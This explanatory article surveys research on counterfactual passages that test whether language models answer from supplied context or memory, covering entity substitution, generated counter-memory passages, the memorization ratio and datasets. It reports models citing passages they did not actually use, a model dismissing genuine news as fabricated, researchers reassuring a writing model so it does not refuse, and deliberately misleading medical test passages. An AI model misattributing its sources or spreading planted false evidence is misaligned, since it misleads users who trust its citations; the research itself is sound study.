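# Generated counterfactual passages as a test of whether language models rely on evidence or on memory

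## What is a conflict between context and memory, and why create one on purpose?

A large language model can answer a factual question from memory or from context. Its memory, also called parametric knowledge, is what it learned in training and stored in its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. The context is the text that a user or program supplies with the question. A context-memory conflict occurs when the context supports one answer and the model's memory supports another. Researchers create these conflicts on purpose because they can tell which source produced an answer only when the two disagree.

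A model whose training text ends in 2024 has learned that the Pope is Francis. A newspaper article from June 2025 names Leo XIV. If a user pastes the article above the question "Who is the Pope?", the answer in the article conflicts with the one in the model's memory.

For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries examined how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. According to The Standard's *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says*, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the Pope was Francis, and Copilot and Gemini told two Dutch broadcasters the same, although Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The obvious explanation is outdated memory, but the answer alone can't confirm this, because an assistant that searched the web and found an old article would have given the same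 reply.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Knowing which source a model used matters most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. A retriever picked out the chunks that best matched the question, and a generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, wrote the answer from the question and those chunks. Part of the appeal was that when the world changes, an operator can replace the document collection without changing the model. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used a simpler version that fetches Wikipedia text with an off-the-shelf search system and adds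 it to the question.

A model that retrieves documents can still answer from memory. Lewis and colleagues tested their retrieval system on Natural Questions, a standard collection of questions that people have asked. When none of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. Memory probably accounts for much of that, though not necessarily all, because a document can hold useful clues without stating the answer. There was clearer evidence of memory when the system wrote about Ernest Hemingway. Once it had begun a book title, it seemed able to finish it without relying on any particular document. The system's text generator, used on its own and given only "The Sun", continued with "Also Rises".

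### What a disagreement reveals

Suppose a model is asked "Who did US fight in world war 1?" and given a passage on the American declaration of war against Germany in April 1917. It answers "Germany", which is correct and supported by the passage, but a model that ignored the passage would have given the same answer, so we can't tell which source it used. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They change "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage and ask again. Answering "Taiwan" now suggests that the model relied on the passage, while answering "Germany" suggests that it relied on memory. In their illustration, the model still answers "Germany".

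Counterfactual passages are still needed when a RAG system names the document behind each claim, because a model can cite a passage it did not use. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested six open models for this. They took a value that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims kept the original value and so had come from memory. In the four larger models, at least 89% of those claims still carried a citation. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has just written. Before the edit, a reader who followed the citation would have found a passage that agreed with the claim, and could not have known that the passage played no part in producing it.

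The method tests the model on an altered passage, so any conclusion about the unaltered one assumes that the model would have treated both alike. That assumption is not entirely safe, because the size of the alteration affects how much the model relies on memory, which is what the test is meant to measure. One model (Qwen2.5-14B) answered from memory in 8.5% of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, and in 17.6% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years.

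The test also works only if the model has a memory to contradict. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, divide questions into those that a model can answer correctly without context and those that it cannot. For the second kind, an altered passage may contradict nothing, or may even match a wrong answer the model would have given anyway. Testers therefore often begin by asking the question without any context, known as a closed-book question, and treat the reply as the memory answer. They have to repeat this for every model, because no fixed list of passages will conflict with the memory of all models. For example, a passage that names Leo XIV as pope conflicts with the memory of a model trained on text up to 2024 but agrees with that of a model trained a year or two later.

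### Three kinds of conflict

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), divides knowledge conflicts into three kinds, one of which is context-memory conflict. Most researchers use this division, and recent work such as *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still adopts it. The second kind is inter-context conflict, in which the supplied texts contradict one another, as when a search returns one article on Pope Francis and another on his successor. The third is intra-memory conflict, in which a model gives different answers to the same question when the wording changes, often because its training text was inconsistent.

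Using several passages can spoil a test of reliance on memory, because the answer may depend on things unrelated to what the model learned in training. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 samples of contradictory context and found a consistent bias towards whichever evidence came earlier. An experimenter who wants to isolate memory is better off starting with a single passage.

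Inconsistency within the model's memory is harder to remove by design. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) points out that experimenters have some control over context-memory conflict because they can always change the context, and that very few studies have examined intra-memory conflict. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, distinguishes static facts, which have only one version, from facts that change over time or depend on the viewpoint. Intra-memory conflict should appear in the second group, because the training text is likely to contain several versions of those facts. If a model has no settled answer to a question, saying that it "followed its memory" means little.

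### False in the world, or contrary to memory

"Counterfactual" ordinarily means contrary to fact, but the test needs a passage that contradicts what the model remembers. The two differ whenever the model is wrong, because a true passage then contradicts its memory.

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes one example in which the model's memory is right and another in which it is wrong. Asked for the capital of the Kingdom of France, ChatGPT correctly answered Paris, and the passage made to contradict it falsely gives the capital as Néma. Asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, ChatGPT wrongly named Martin Ransohoff. The contradicting passage correctly names Otto Preminger, so a model that gives up its memory in this case corrects an error.

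Such cases can be common. On PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works, Xie and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave a wrong closed-book answer 44.4% of the time, GPT-4 48.7% and the small open model Llama2-7B 75.9%. These models date from 2023, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The researchers kept the wrong answers in the experiment, reasoning that a model's parameters store mistaken beliefs just as they store correct ones. A passage that contradicts a wrong answer may still be false, because the replacement may be another wrong name.

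Context and memory can also conflict when neither is false. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) starts from questions with two or more acceptable answers, finds out which one a model favours, and supplies a passage supporting another. Some invented material does not contradict memory. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compares factual, counterfactual and fictional data, and measures how plausible the tested model finds an input instead of inferring this from whether the input is true. In the sense that covers all these experiments, a counterfactual passage is one created to support an answer other than the accepted or remembered one. Its claim need not be false, but whether it is false matters a good deal when judging the model's behaviour.

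### The memorization ratio

To summarise many answers in one number, Longpre and colleagues defined the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = memory answers / (memory answers + context answers)

A context answer is the answer that the conflicting passage supports. Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions, each with a conflicting passage. The model gives its memory answer in 240 cases, the context answer in 560, and neither in the remaining 200, perhaps because it gives a third answer or declines to choose. The ratio, which leaves out those 200 cases, is 240 / (240 + 560) = 0.30. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model never gave the context answer, and a ratio of 0 that it never gave its memory answer.

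The calculation leaves out the 200 other answers, so the model answered only 24% of all the questions from memory even though the ratio is 0.30.

Studies also differ in which questions and answers they count. Longpre and colleagues include only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage, and they count a return to the original answer as memory. Xie and colleagues first ask the question without a passage and treat the model's answer as its memory, whether or not it is correct. Ratios from two papers may therefore describe rather different sets of questions.

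### Should a model yield?

Researchers have not agreed on whether a high or a low ratio is better. Longpre and colleagues regarded a high ratio as a fault because it meant the model was ignoring the document it was given and would keep giving old answers after the facts had changed. Shaier and colleagues agree, arguing that relevant context should always take priority over memory because the world keeps changing. Xie and colleagues, who found that models very readily accept a single contrary passage, also saw a danger in a low ratio, since a malicious tool could feed such a model disinformation.

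Both worries are sound, and they arise from different situations. In their survey, Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflict to two main causes. Either the model's training is out of date and the supplied text is right, or the supplied text contains misinformation and the model's memory is right. A model should accept a correct update and resist a false document. Xu and colleagues criticize proposed remedies for contradicting one another because they do not separate these causes, and conclude that relying blindly on either source is undesirable.

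A model may be unable to distinguish a genuine update from a forgery. For a model trained on text up to 2024, a genuine article about Pope Leo XIV and a forged one about some other new pope are equally unfamiliar, and both contradict "Francis". In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was trying out Google's Gemini 3 and had forgotten to switch on its search tool. According to Storyboard18's report of his account, the model's replies kept giving the year as 2024, and when he showed it news articles and search screenshots, its replies described them as fabrications. This is a single anecdote, but the same suspicion would have been appropriate if the articles had been forged.

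The same model can rely on memory when told to use the passage, and on the passage when told to use memory. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 tasks with explicit instructions on which source to use. When told to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage contradicted its memory in an implausible way than if the two agreed. When told to rely only on memory, its score fell from 89.2% to 33.7% if the prompt included a plausible passage that contradicted its memory.

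A model can also tell the user that the sources disagree. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* that testers should check for this as well as for which answer the model chooses. When they gave five frontier models false passages with multiple-choice questions, only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. The memorization ratio does not distinguish a model that adopts a passage silently from one that adopts it with a warning. A reader cannot interpret the ratio without knowing whether the passages were true and what the model was asked to do.

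### Two ways to make a conflict

Real documents do contradict models, but Augenstein reports that such conflicts are rare in retrieved material. Researchers create them on purpose because they want thousands for a controlled experiment, with the answer each source supports known in advance. They can edit an existing passage, most often by entity substitution, which replaces the answer's name with another, as in the case of Germany and Taiwan. They can also have a language model write a new passage supporting a different answer, which Xie and colleagues call counter-memory. By 2024 this second method had become more common. Xu and colleagues list five context-memory datasets, ranging from 1,952 to 20,091 items, of which four consist of generated text and one of substitutions.

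## How are conflicting passages made by editing existing text?

Longpre and colleagues automated entity substitution in 2021. In a 2024 survey of the field, Shaier and colleagues found that it was the most popular way to test question-answering systems on conflicting information.

The procedure starts from a question, its answer and a passage that contains the answer. A program called spaCy, which recognises names in text, checks whether the answer is a person, a date, a number, an organisation or a location. If the answer is none of these, the procedure drops the question. Otherwise, it replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with a single substitute. The question stays the same, and the substitute becomes the context answer.

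Restricting edits to names excludes many questions. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) applied a similar procedure to 174,640 question-answer pairs and obtained 99,094 usable edits. In 64% of the pairs that yielded no usable edit, the answer matched no recognised name, usually because it was a description, a common noun, or a yes or no. Edited passages therefore test questions about who, where, when and how many, but rarely why.

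### Choosing the replacement

Longpre and colleagues use the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" to illustrate their four policies for choosing a replacement. The original passage describes the gates as "guarded by Saint Peter (the keeper of the 'keys to the kingdom')". Two of the policies use Wikidata, an open database of people, places and things that lists their alternative names. The researchers estimated popularity from monthly Wikipedia page views.

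| Policy | Source of the replacement | Saint Peter becomes | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | An answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Popularity | A Wikidata entry of the same type, within a chosen range of popularity | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type from the same dataset | the United Nations | 16% | not rated |
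| Alias | Another name for the same answer | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| No edit | | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |

The last two columns give the researchers' own ratings of 80 to 100 passages per policy. A passage counted as fluent if the new name fit grammatically. It counted as correct if a grader who read the question and the passage highlighted the new name as the answer. Passages edited by corpus substitution failed this check 18% of the time, but the original passages failed it 9% of the time, so the edits probably caused only about half of the failures.

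Corpus substitution is the standard policy. Type swaps deliberately produce nonsense to test whether a model rejects it, and popularity substitution tests whether a model is more likely to adopt a famous name than an obscure one. Alias substitution creates no conflict because it uses another name for the same entity, such as Simon Peter and Saint Peter. It shows how much a model's answers change when only the wording changes.

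Shaier and colleagues instead blank out the answer and have DistilBERT, a small language model trained to fill gaps in text, propose up to ten alternatives. Unlike a random draw from a list of names, this method takes account of the surrounding words.

### What the first experiments found

Longpre and colleagues tested T5, a text-generating model from Google, after fine-tuning it (training it further) to answer questions from the Natural Questions dataset using one retrieved passage per question. In the test, they gave it either a passage known to contain the answer or the edited version of that passage.

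With corpus substitution, the memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers appeared in that set, and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not. Most of the "memory" in this experiment therefore seems to have come from fine-tuning, and little from T5's pretraining. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, drew the same conclusion from a different reader (the part of a retrieval system that writes the answer). Testers now usually use a general-purpose model without first training it on the same set of questions, so the 2021 figures are a poor guide to current models' behavior.

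The same caution applies to the best-known result, which concerns model size. As T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% on questions whose answers had appeared in training, with no sign of levelling off. This may be only because a larger model can store more of its fine-tuning answers. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports a slight trend in the opposite direction. Between the Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, a measure of how often the model kept to the real-world answer fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. That test uses misleading examples in the prompt, and the models weren't fine-tuned on its questions, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

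Retrieval quality during training also affected memorization. When Longpre and colleagues trained readers on lower-ranked passages, which contained the answer less often, the memorization ratio rose. A reader whose training passages often lack the answer has to learn to answer without them. Training on passages that always contained the answer nearly eliminated memorization. Chen and colleagues also found very little memorization in a reader trained with up to 100 passages per question, which nearly always included the answer.

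The kind of replacement also affected the result. On questions close to the training data, the reader was more likely to accept a popular name than an obscure one. When a type swap replaced a number or date with a word, the reader gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this may, by accident, partly protect such readers against attackers who plant obviously false text.

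### Answers that match neither source

The reader often gave neither the original answer nor the replacement. Chen and colleagues quote one result from the 2021 experiments in which the reader gave the original answer 17% of the time, the replacement 47% of the time, and neither the remaining 36% of the time.

Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such answers to corpus-substituted passages. In 19 cases, the reader had invented an answer. For example, one edited passage stated that "El Pollo Loco", Spanish for "the crazy chicken", means "Chile", and the reader answered "the oiled bird". In seven cases, the reader had copied an irrelevant phrase from the passage. Another 13 were included because the scoring accepts only exact matches. Eight of these were variants of the old or new answer, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", and five were other correct answers.

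Some of these failures have nothing to do with memory. The researchers also tested an extractive reader, a model that can only copy a phrase from the passage and so can't return an answer that the edit has removed. Its memorization ratio was negligible, as expected, but it still gave a wrong phrase at least 15% of the time on questions it had answered correctly before the edit. Alias substitution, which leaves the passage and the model's memory in agreement, produced "other" answers at least as often in the T5 reader, so an edit can disrupt a model's answer without creating a conflict.

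### What an edit leaves behind

An edit changes the answer's name but leaves the facts about the old answer in place. *DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which "Ukraine" becomes "Brazil". In the edited passage, Brazil borders Poland, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania, Moldova, Russia and Belarus, so a reader who knows a little geography can tell that the passage is about Ukraine.

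Such leftovers make the test harder to interpret. A model that answers "Ukraine" may have ignored the passage, or it may have used the list of neighbours to work out which country the passage describes. The second route requires careful reading as well as memory, but the memorization ratio counts both routes as memory. Aharoni and colleagues trained a model to state its answer from memory separately. That answer was correct 44.7% of the time when the model saw an edited passage and 31.1% when it saw no passage. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to use hints in the edited text.

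Newer datasets have the same defect. In one Faithfulness-QA passage, the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the local baseball team is the Amritsar White Sox, because the procedure replaced "Chicago" throughout. The procedure also does not update pronouns, so a passage may still use "he" after a woman's name replaces a man's. Ju and colleagues report that all 200 passages in a random audit passed their quality checks, but the checks covered only whether the new name was present, the old name was gone, the text had changed and its length was reasonable. They acknowledge that passing these checks does not establish that a passage makes sense.

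Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that the model gave the original answer more often when the name replacing it suited the question better. They had found that corpus substitution could produce unsuitable replacements, such as "Heartbreak Hotel" as the answer to "who did the lions play on thanksgiving last year", so they tried names from two datasets: AmbigQA, which lists answers to other readings of an ambiguous question, and SituatedQA, which lists answers that were right at another time. After they had edited every passage that contained the original answer, the model still gave it in 5.8% of cases with AmbigQA names, compared with 2.4% with random names on the same questions. The corresponding figures for SituatedQA were 14.6% and 4.7%.

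This does not show that models distrust plausible names. The SituatedQA test had only 55 questions, and its more suitable names also raised the share of context answers, from 39.5% to 58.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute the surprising result largely to overlap with the training data, because the answers to about 95% of the SituatedQA questions had occurred in training, compared with 86% in the full set. On questions without overlap, with half of the relevant passages edited, the more suitable names produced lower memorization ratios than random ones. But only three of the SituatedQA questions had no overlap. Overlap also can't explain the AmbigQA result, because it was lower for those questions, at 78%, than for the full set. The safest conclusion is that the choice of name matters less than whether the model was trained on the original answer.

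### Why researchers still edit passages

Researchers still use edited passages because each one is nearly identical to its original. If a model answers "Germany" with the original passage and "Taiwan" with the edited one, the replaced name must have changed the answer, since the two texts have the same length, style, vocabulary and order. A newly written passage differs from the original in all of these respects, and any of them could affect the answer.

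*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) uses NQ-Swap, a collection of Natural Questions passages edited by the 2021 method. It tests a model on the same question with no passage, the original passage, the edited passage and an unrelated passage. Comparing the results for the original and edited passages isolates the effect of the conflict, while the unrelated passage shows the effect of adding any passage, relevant or not. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) uses NQ-Swap to find cases in which a model keeps the original answer despite the edit, then tests whether adjusting the model's internal activity makes it switch to the edited one.

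*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) applies the technique to marking keys instead of passages, to test language models that grade answers. It replaces the correct answer in the key with another of the same type, for example the footballer Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, and checks whether the model still follows the key.

Replacing a name removes the old answer from the passage, so a reader that still gives that answer cannot have copied it from the text. Other small edits can leave the answer in place. Chen and colleagues also altered the verb, so that "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" became "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East". Asked when the team last won its division, a reader given one such passage still gave the original answer about 75% of the time. This is a reading error, but it is little evidence of reliance on memory, because "1995" is still in the passage and the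 reader could have copied it.

### Edited passages as training data

If models rely on memory because their training passages usually agree with it, training them on passages that contradict it should reduce that reliance. Longpre and colleagues added an edited copy of every retrieved training passage that contained the answer, which enlarged the training set by a quarter. The memorization ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on training questions and from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions with familiar answers.

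Accuracy on unedited passages improved where memory helped least. It rose by 7.1 points, to 40.0%, on questions whose answers had not appeared in training, and by 4.4 points, to 25.8%, on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles that the reader had not trained on. It fell by 6 points on the training questions, presumably because the reader could no longer rely on memorised answers.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), drawing on earlier work by Goyal and colleagues, explains that a model comes to rely more on memory when it already knows the answers to many of its training examples. Such examples reward the model equally whether it reads the answer or remembers it.

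Aharoni and colleagues trained T5 to give two answers at once, one from the passage and one from memory. For the passage about Brazil, the targets were "Brazil" and "Ukraine". They added examples with an empty or random passage, for which the first target was "unanswerable". On edited passages, the largest model (11 billion parameters) gave the correct answer from the passage 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a model trained only on ordinary passages. A model given the same training but asked for only one answer did equally well, so adding the second answer did not reduce accuracy.

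The model did not fully separate the two answers, which were identical for 18.5% of the edited passages when they should have differed. After an edit replaced Sigmund Freud in a passage on the origins of psychoanalysis, the model gave "Austrian neurologist Robert Remak" as both the passage's answer and its own. On questions whose answers had not appeared in fine-tuning, the memory answer was right only 12.7% of the time, so it mostly reflected what the model had learned in fine-tuning.

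Ju and colleagues built Faithfulness-QA for training on a larger scale, but they had not yet trained a model on it, so its value is unproven. An AI agent carried out the research and drafted the paper under human supervision. Each of the 99,094 samples includes both the original passage and the edited one, which may prove useful. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) studied a related task, in which models learn to answer when a passage contains enough information and to decline when it does not. Models trained on both a sufficient and an insufficient passage for the same question mostly did best. When the two kinds of passage came from different datasets, the models' behaviour tended to depend on which dataset a passage came from instead of on its content.

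### Does this training teach reading or indiscriminate belief?

A model trained to give the edited passage's answer could succeed either by reading the passage more carefully or by learning to repeat any name of the right type that appears in it.

There is some evidence that training on edited passages improves reading. Longpre and colleagues found accuracy gains on unedited passages, where the model still had to find the true answer. DisentQA provides stronger evidence from random passages. Among models that gave a single answer, one trained on ordinary, empty and random passages correctly declined to answer from a random passage 27.7% of the time, compared with 99.3% for one also trained on edited passages. A model that had merely learned to repeat any name in the passage would have done badly on this test.

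The single-answer model with the full training was more accurate on edited passages (85.0%) than on ordinary ones (78.3%). Aharoni and colleagues suspect that it could detect the slightly unnatural text in the edited passages. If so, it had partly learned to recognise edits, which would not help with a well-written false document.

This training doesn't teach a model to tell true passages from false ones. Faithfulness-QA labels "Amritsar" as the faithful answer even though the next word is "Illinois", so a model that noticed the contradiction and rejected the passage would be penalised. Shaier and colleagues found that most systems that were easily distracted by irrelevant words were also more likely to follow a conflicting passage. Adding distracting text cut DistilBERT's accuracy from 97.4% to 4.0% on science questions it could answer without help, yet it was among the best at adopting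 the answer in an altered passage (73.0%). Shaier and colleagues suggest that such systems attend to everything in the context. None of these systems had been trained on edited passages, so the result is only a warning that a model can follow a passage without reading it well.

*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) proposes a measure, "situated faithfulness", that would show when a model accepts passages indiscriminately. It averages the model's accuracy with correct passages and its accuracy with incorrect ones. A model that copied every passage would score 100% with correct passages and 0% with incorrect ones, for an average of 50%. A model that ignored every passage and answered 60% of the questions correctly from memory would average 60%. If the second model used passages well, it could at best score 100% with correct passages and 60% with incorrect ones, for an average of 80%. Training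 that always rewards the replacement name pushes a model towards the 50% score. DisentQA's second answer still shows the original name, but the user has to decide which of the two answers to believe.

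## How is a wholly new counterfactual passage written and checked?

A researcher who needs a conflicting passage can also have a language model write one from scratch. The new passage supports the other answer from its first sentence, so it need not contain leftovers like the list of Ukraine's neighbours in a text about Brazil. But the researcher can't predict what the model will write and so has to check much more than whether one name has replaced another.

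Question-answering tests with contradictory text, such as Pan and colleagues' *ContraQA* (2021), predate this method. In *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) mention two other groups that obtained false documents indirectly, from what a model invents by accident when it writes a response. Xie and colleagues generated false passages deliberately and based each one on an answer that the tested model had already given.

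### From a question to a passage

The pipeline starts with the closed-book question. The model must give its answer in one paragraph and its reason in a second. Xie and colleagues treat the second paragraph as a written-out version of the model's memory and reuse it in a later check. They tried ten wordings of the instruction and kept the most stable one. If the model replied that it did not know, or did not give both an answer and a reason, they dropped the question.

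The pipeline then chooses the counter-answer. PopQA stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as a country, "capital" and a city. If the model answered correctly, the pipeline picks another object of the same relation that does not match any accepted answer. If the model answered wrongly, the pipeline uses PopQA's correct answer. A template then turns the counter-answer into a claim, such as "Néma is the capital of Kingdom of France".

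The researchers also used StrategyQA, a set of 2,290 true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. These questions have no name to replace, so ChatGPT writes one claim supporting "true" and one supporting "false", and the pipeline uses whichever contradicts the model's answer.

ChatGPT then receives the claim and an instruction to write a short piece of evidence for it. The instruction allows invented content, but "it should be as realistic as possible". ChatGPT wrote the passages for all eight tested models, including GPT-4. In a trial with 1,000 items, models accepted ChatGPT's passages as readily as GPT-4's, so the researchers used ChatGPT, which was cheaper.

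### The two checks

An entailment model reads two texts and judges whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Xie and colleagues used one called DeBERTa-V2 to check each item: the tested model's own explanation had to support its answer, and the new passage had to support the counter-answer. When the researchers judged 200 random examples by hand, the entailment model was right on 99% of them. This figure does not separate wrongly accepted texts from wrongly rejected ones. If nearly all 200 texts did support their claims, a check that passed everything would have scored almost as well.

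The second check tests whether the model's memory is firm. The researchers gave the model its own explanation as the only evidence, asked the question again and dropped the item if the answer changed. On PopQA, the answer changed in 2.3% of cases for Llama2-70B and 16.6% for Vicuna-33B, with the other models in between.

An answer can change for different reasons. ChatGPT first answered that an NBA game could not be completed within the span of the Six-Day War, because the war lasted only six days and a game takes about two hours. Shown this explanation, it answered "True". The first answer was wrong, and the check rightly removed it. In another case, ChatGPT named Trudie Styler as the mother of Eliot Sumner. Its explanation described her as the wife of Sting, Eliot's father, but did not say she was Eliot's mother. On the second pass, ChatGPT replied that the information did not mention the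 mother. It may have reliably remembered who the mother was and only left this out of the explanation.

The checks remove a large part of PopQA, and how much depends on the model:

| Questions remaining after each step | ChatGPT | Llama2-7B | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 14,267 | 14,267 | 14,267 |
| The model gives an answer and a reason | 12,435 | 14,197 | 14,219 |
| The reason supports the answer | 9,359 | 12,332 | 9,177 |
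| The answer stays the same when the model sees the reason | 8,920 | 11,733 | 7,624 |
| The new passage supports the counter-answer | 7,949 | 8,027 | 3,787 |

ChatGPT wrote the new passages for all three models, yet the last step removed 11% of the remaining items for ChatGPT and 50% for Vicuna-33B. Presumably the models' different answers led to different claims, some of them harder to support. The remaining questions are those on which the model has a firm memory and ChatGPT could write a passage supporting a contradictory claim. The results may not hold for questions on which a model's memory is weaker, and each model's memorization ratio comes from a different set of questions.

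### A false capital and a true producer

ChatGPT correctly named Paris as the capital of the Kingdom of France, citing the city's central location, strategic importance and long history as a royal centre. The replacement answer was Néma, a town in Mauritania. ChatGPT then wrote a passage in which the French government's official website lists Néma as the capital, and the town has the royal palace, the seat of government and numerous museums.

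The passage is coherent, since every sentence is about Néma and no Paris landmarks remain, but it is not very plausible. It includes a website for a kingdom that no longer exists, and it does not explain how a town in West Africa came to govern France. ChatGPT had offered reasons for Paris, but for Néma it mostly listed things any capital has. The entailment model passes such a text because it checks only whether the text supports the claim.

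Another passage in the dataset does give some explanation of how its claim could be true. The claim is that Yasunori Mitsuda, who writes music for video games, composed the opera *Orlando finto pazzo*. ChatGPT invented an invitation from a director, several months of studying Italian opera and a premiere at La Scala in 2019. But the opera that ChatGPT recalled from memory is by Vivaldi and dates from 1714, and nothing in the passage rules out that he wrote it. A careful reader could conclude that there are two operas with the same title.

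The pipeline handles a wrong memory in almost the same way. ChatGPT supported its wrong answer about *The Cardinal* with details of Martin Ransohoff's career, including his part in founding the company behind *The Addams Family*. The new passage supports Otto Preminger as the producer. It describes a 1963 film that he directed, starring Tom Tryon, with several Academy Award nominations and more than $10 million at the box office. The claim about the producer is true, but ChatGPT was allowed to invent details, as it was for Néma, so the other details could still be false.

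### Choosing which claim to defend

Monea and colleagues later also had a model argue for chosen claims, but for their Fakepedia dataset they chose claims to which a model would give a very low probability. They began with 27,610 facts from Wikipedia and kept the 5,327 for which GPT2-XL, an older and much smaller model than ChatGPT, ranked the true object as the most probable next word. For each fact, they then selected the four replacement objects from the same category to which GPT2-XL gave the lowest probability. This produced 21,308 false claims, and GPT-3.5 wrote a paragraph for each.

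A very unlikely replacement makes the test clearer, because a model that gives it as the answer can hardly have got it from a vague memory. But it also makes the passage less plausible. In one paragraph, Nintendo is the developer of iOS 8, the operating system for Apple's phones. The researchers selected the facts with GPT2-XL but wanted to test other models, so they asked those models to choose between the true and the false object without a passage. All of them chose the true one more than 90% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

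Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, varied the cause of the conflict. They took 2,863,205 claims from a copy of Wikidata and had Llama-3-70B write the evidence. The resulting dataset has 7,453,853 pairs of a claim and a passage, and 553,117 questions. In a misinformation conflict, they replaced the object of a fact. In a temporal conflict, they also added a future date, as in the claim that Elon Musk is the CEO of Google in 2035. In a semantic conflict, they wrote a new description of the subject, so that the passage was about a different person with the same name, such as another Elon Musk who attended a different university.

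The temporal and semantic passages don't strictly contradict the facts a model has memorized. Musk can run Tesla today and Google in 2035, and two men can share a name. A model can therefore give the passage's answer without overriding a memorized fact, so a low memorization ratio is weaker evidence of choosing the passage over memory here than with misinformation.

Both datasets still rely on facts about named things. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) included counterfactual passages in *FaithEval* for multiple-choice science questions from the ARC Challenge set. They built and validated their material in four stages, using a language model and human judges. The benchmark has about 4,900 problems, but many test something else, such as whether a model notices that its documents disagree or don't contain the answer.

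According to *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, the counterfactual passages in FaithEval contradict common sense or world knowledge, whether or not the tested model has that knowledge. So when Luo and colleagues reused the passages, they asked their five models each question five times without the passage and kept the question only if every model was right at least 80% of the time. They applied the same filter to PopQA items from the dataset of Xie and colleagues, because the memory answers in that dataset came from the 2023 version of GPT-4 and a newer model may answer differently.

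For their own passages, Luo and colleagues sampled 150 questions on health, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions. A language model searched each question for a wrong option that someone could mistake for the truth and that could matter in a real decision, rejecting numerical slips and obvious nonsense. It found one for 142 questions. All five tested models reliably answered 86 of these correctly without a passage, and only those 86 went on to the next stage. These wrong options should be harder to dismiss than Néma or Nintendo, because the language model picked each as the one most likely to pass for the truth.

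### Writing the passage

When a model writes a passage supporting a claim that conflicts with its stored knowledge, the wording may hint that the claim is false. One ChatGPT passage supporting the claim that snow is black opens with "Contrary to popular belief". The passage about Néma ends with a statement that there is no doubt. Such phrases could act as cues that something is wrong, and the tested model might then reject the passage because of its tone.

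Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by banning words like "counterintuitive" and "surprisingly" and by using the same prompt for true and false answers. They told the writing model only that the answer may or may not reflect established consensus. This blinding is limited, because a capable model probably knows the correct answer anyway. They also assured the model at some length that no patient would ever see the text and that refusing to write it would protect no one, presumably because models often refuse such requests.

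A second model rewrites the result in three formats. The casual version is a three-sentence LinkedIn-style post with an invented author and a reaction count. The medium version is an encyclopedia-style article with at least five citations, and the formal version is a professional paper with at least eight references. Su and colleagues had also varied style, with passages that resemble Wikipedia, a book or the news.

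One of the health questions describes an 18-year-old with a stab wound to the chest, very low blood pressure, swollen neck veins and inaudible heart sounds. The correct next step is pericardiocentesis, which drains fluid from the sac around the heart, but the documents recommend thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs. The patient's normal breath sounds and centred windpipe count against thoracentesis. Unlike the passage about Néma, the medium version explains away the contrary evidence. It has an explanation for both findings, such as that breath sounds may be hard to assess in a noisy resuscitation.

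The casual version has only 120 words, compared with 581 for the medium one, so it has little room for such detail. If a model treats the formats differently, the cause may be how much detail they contain rather than how authoritative they sound. Luo and colleagues suggest this explanation for one model's behaviour.

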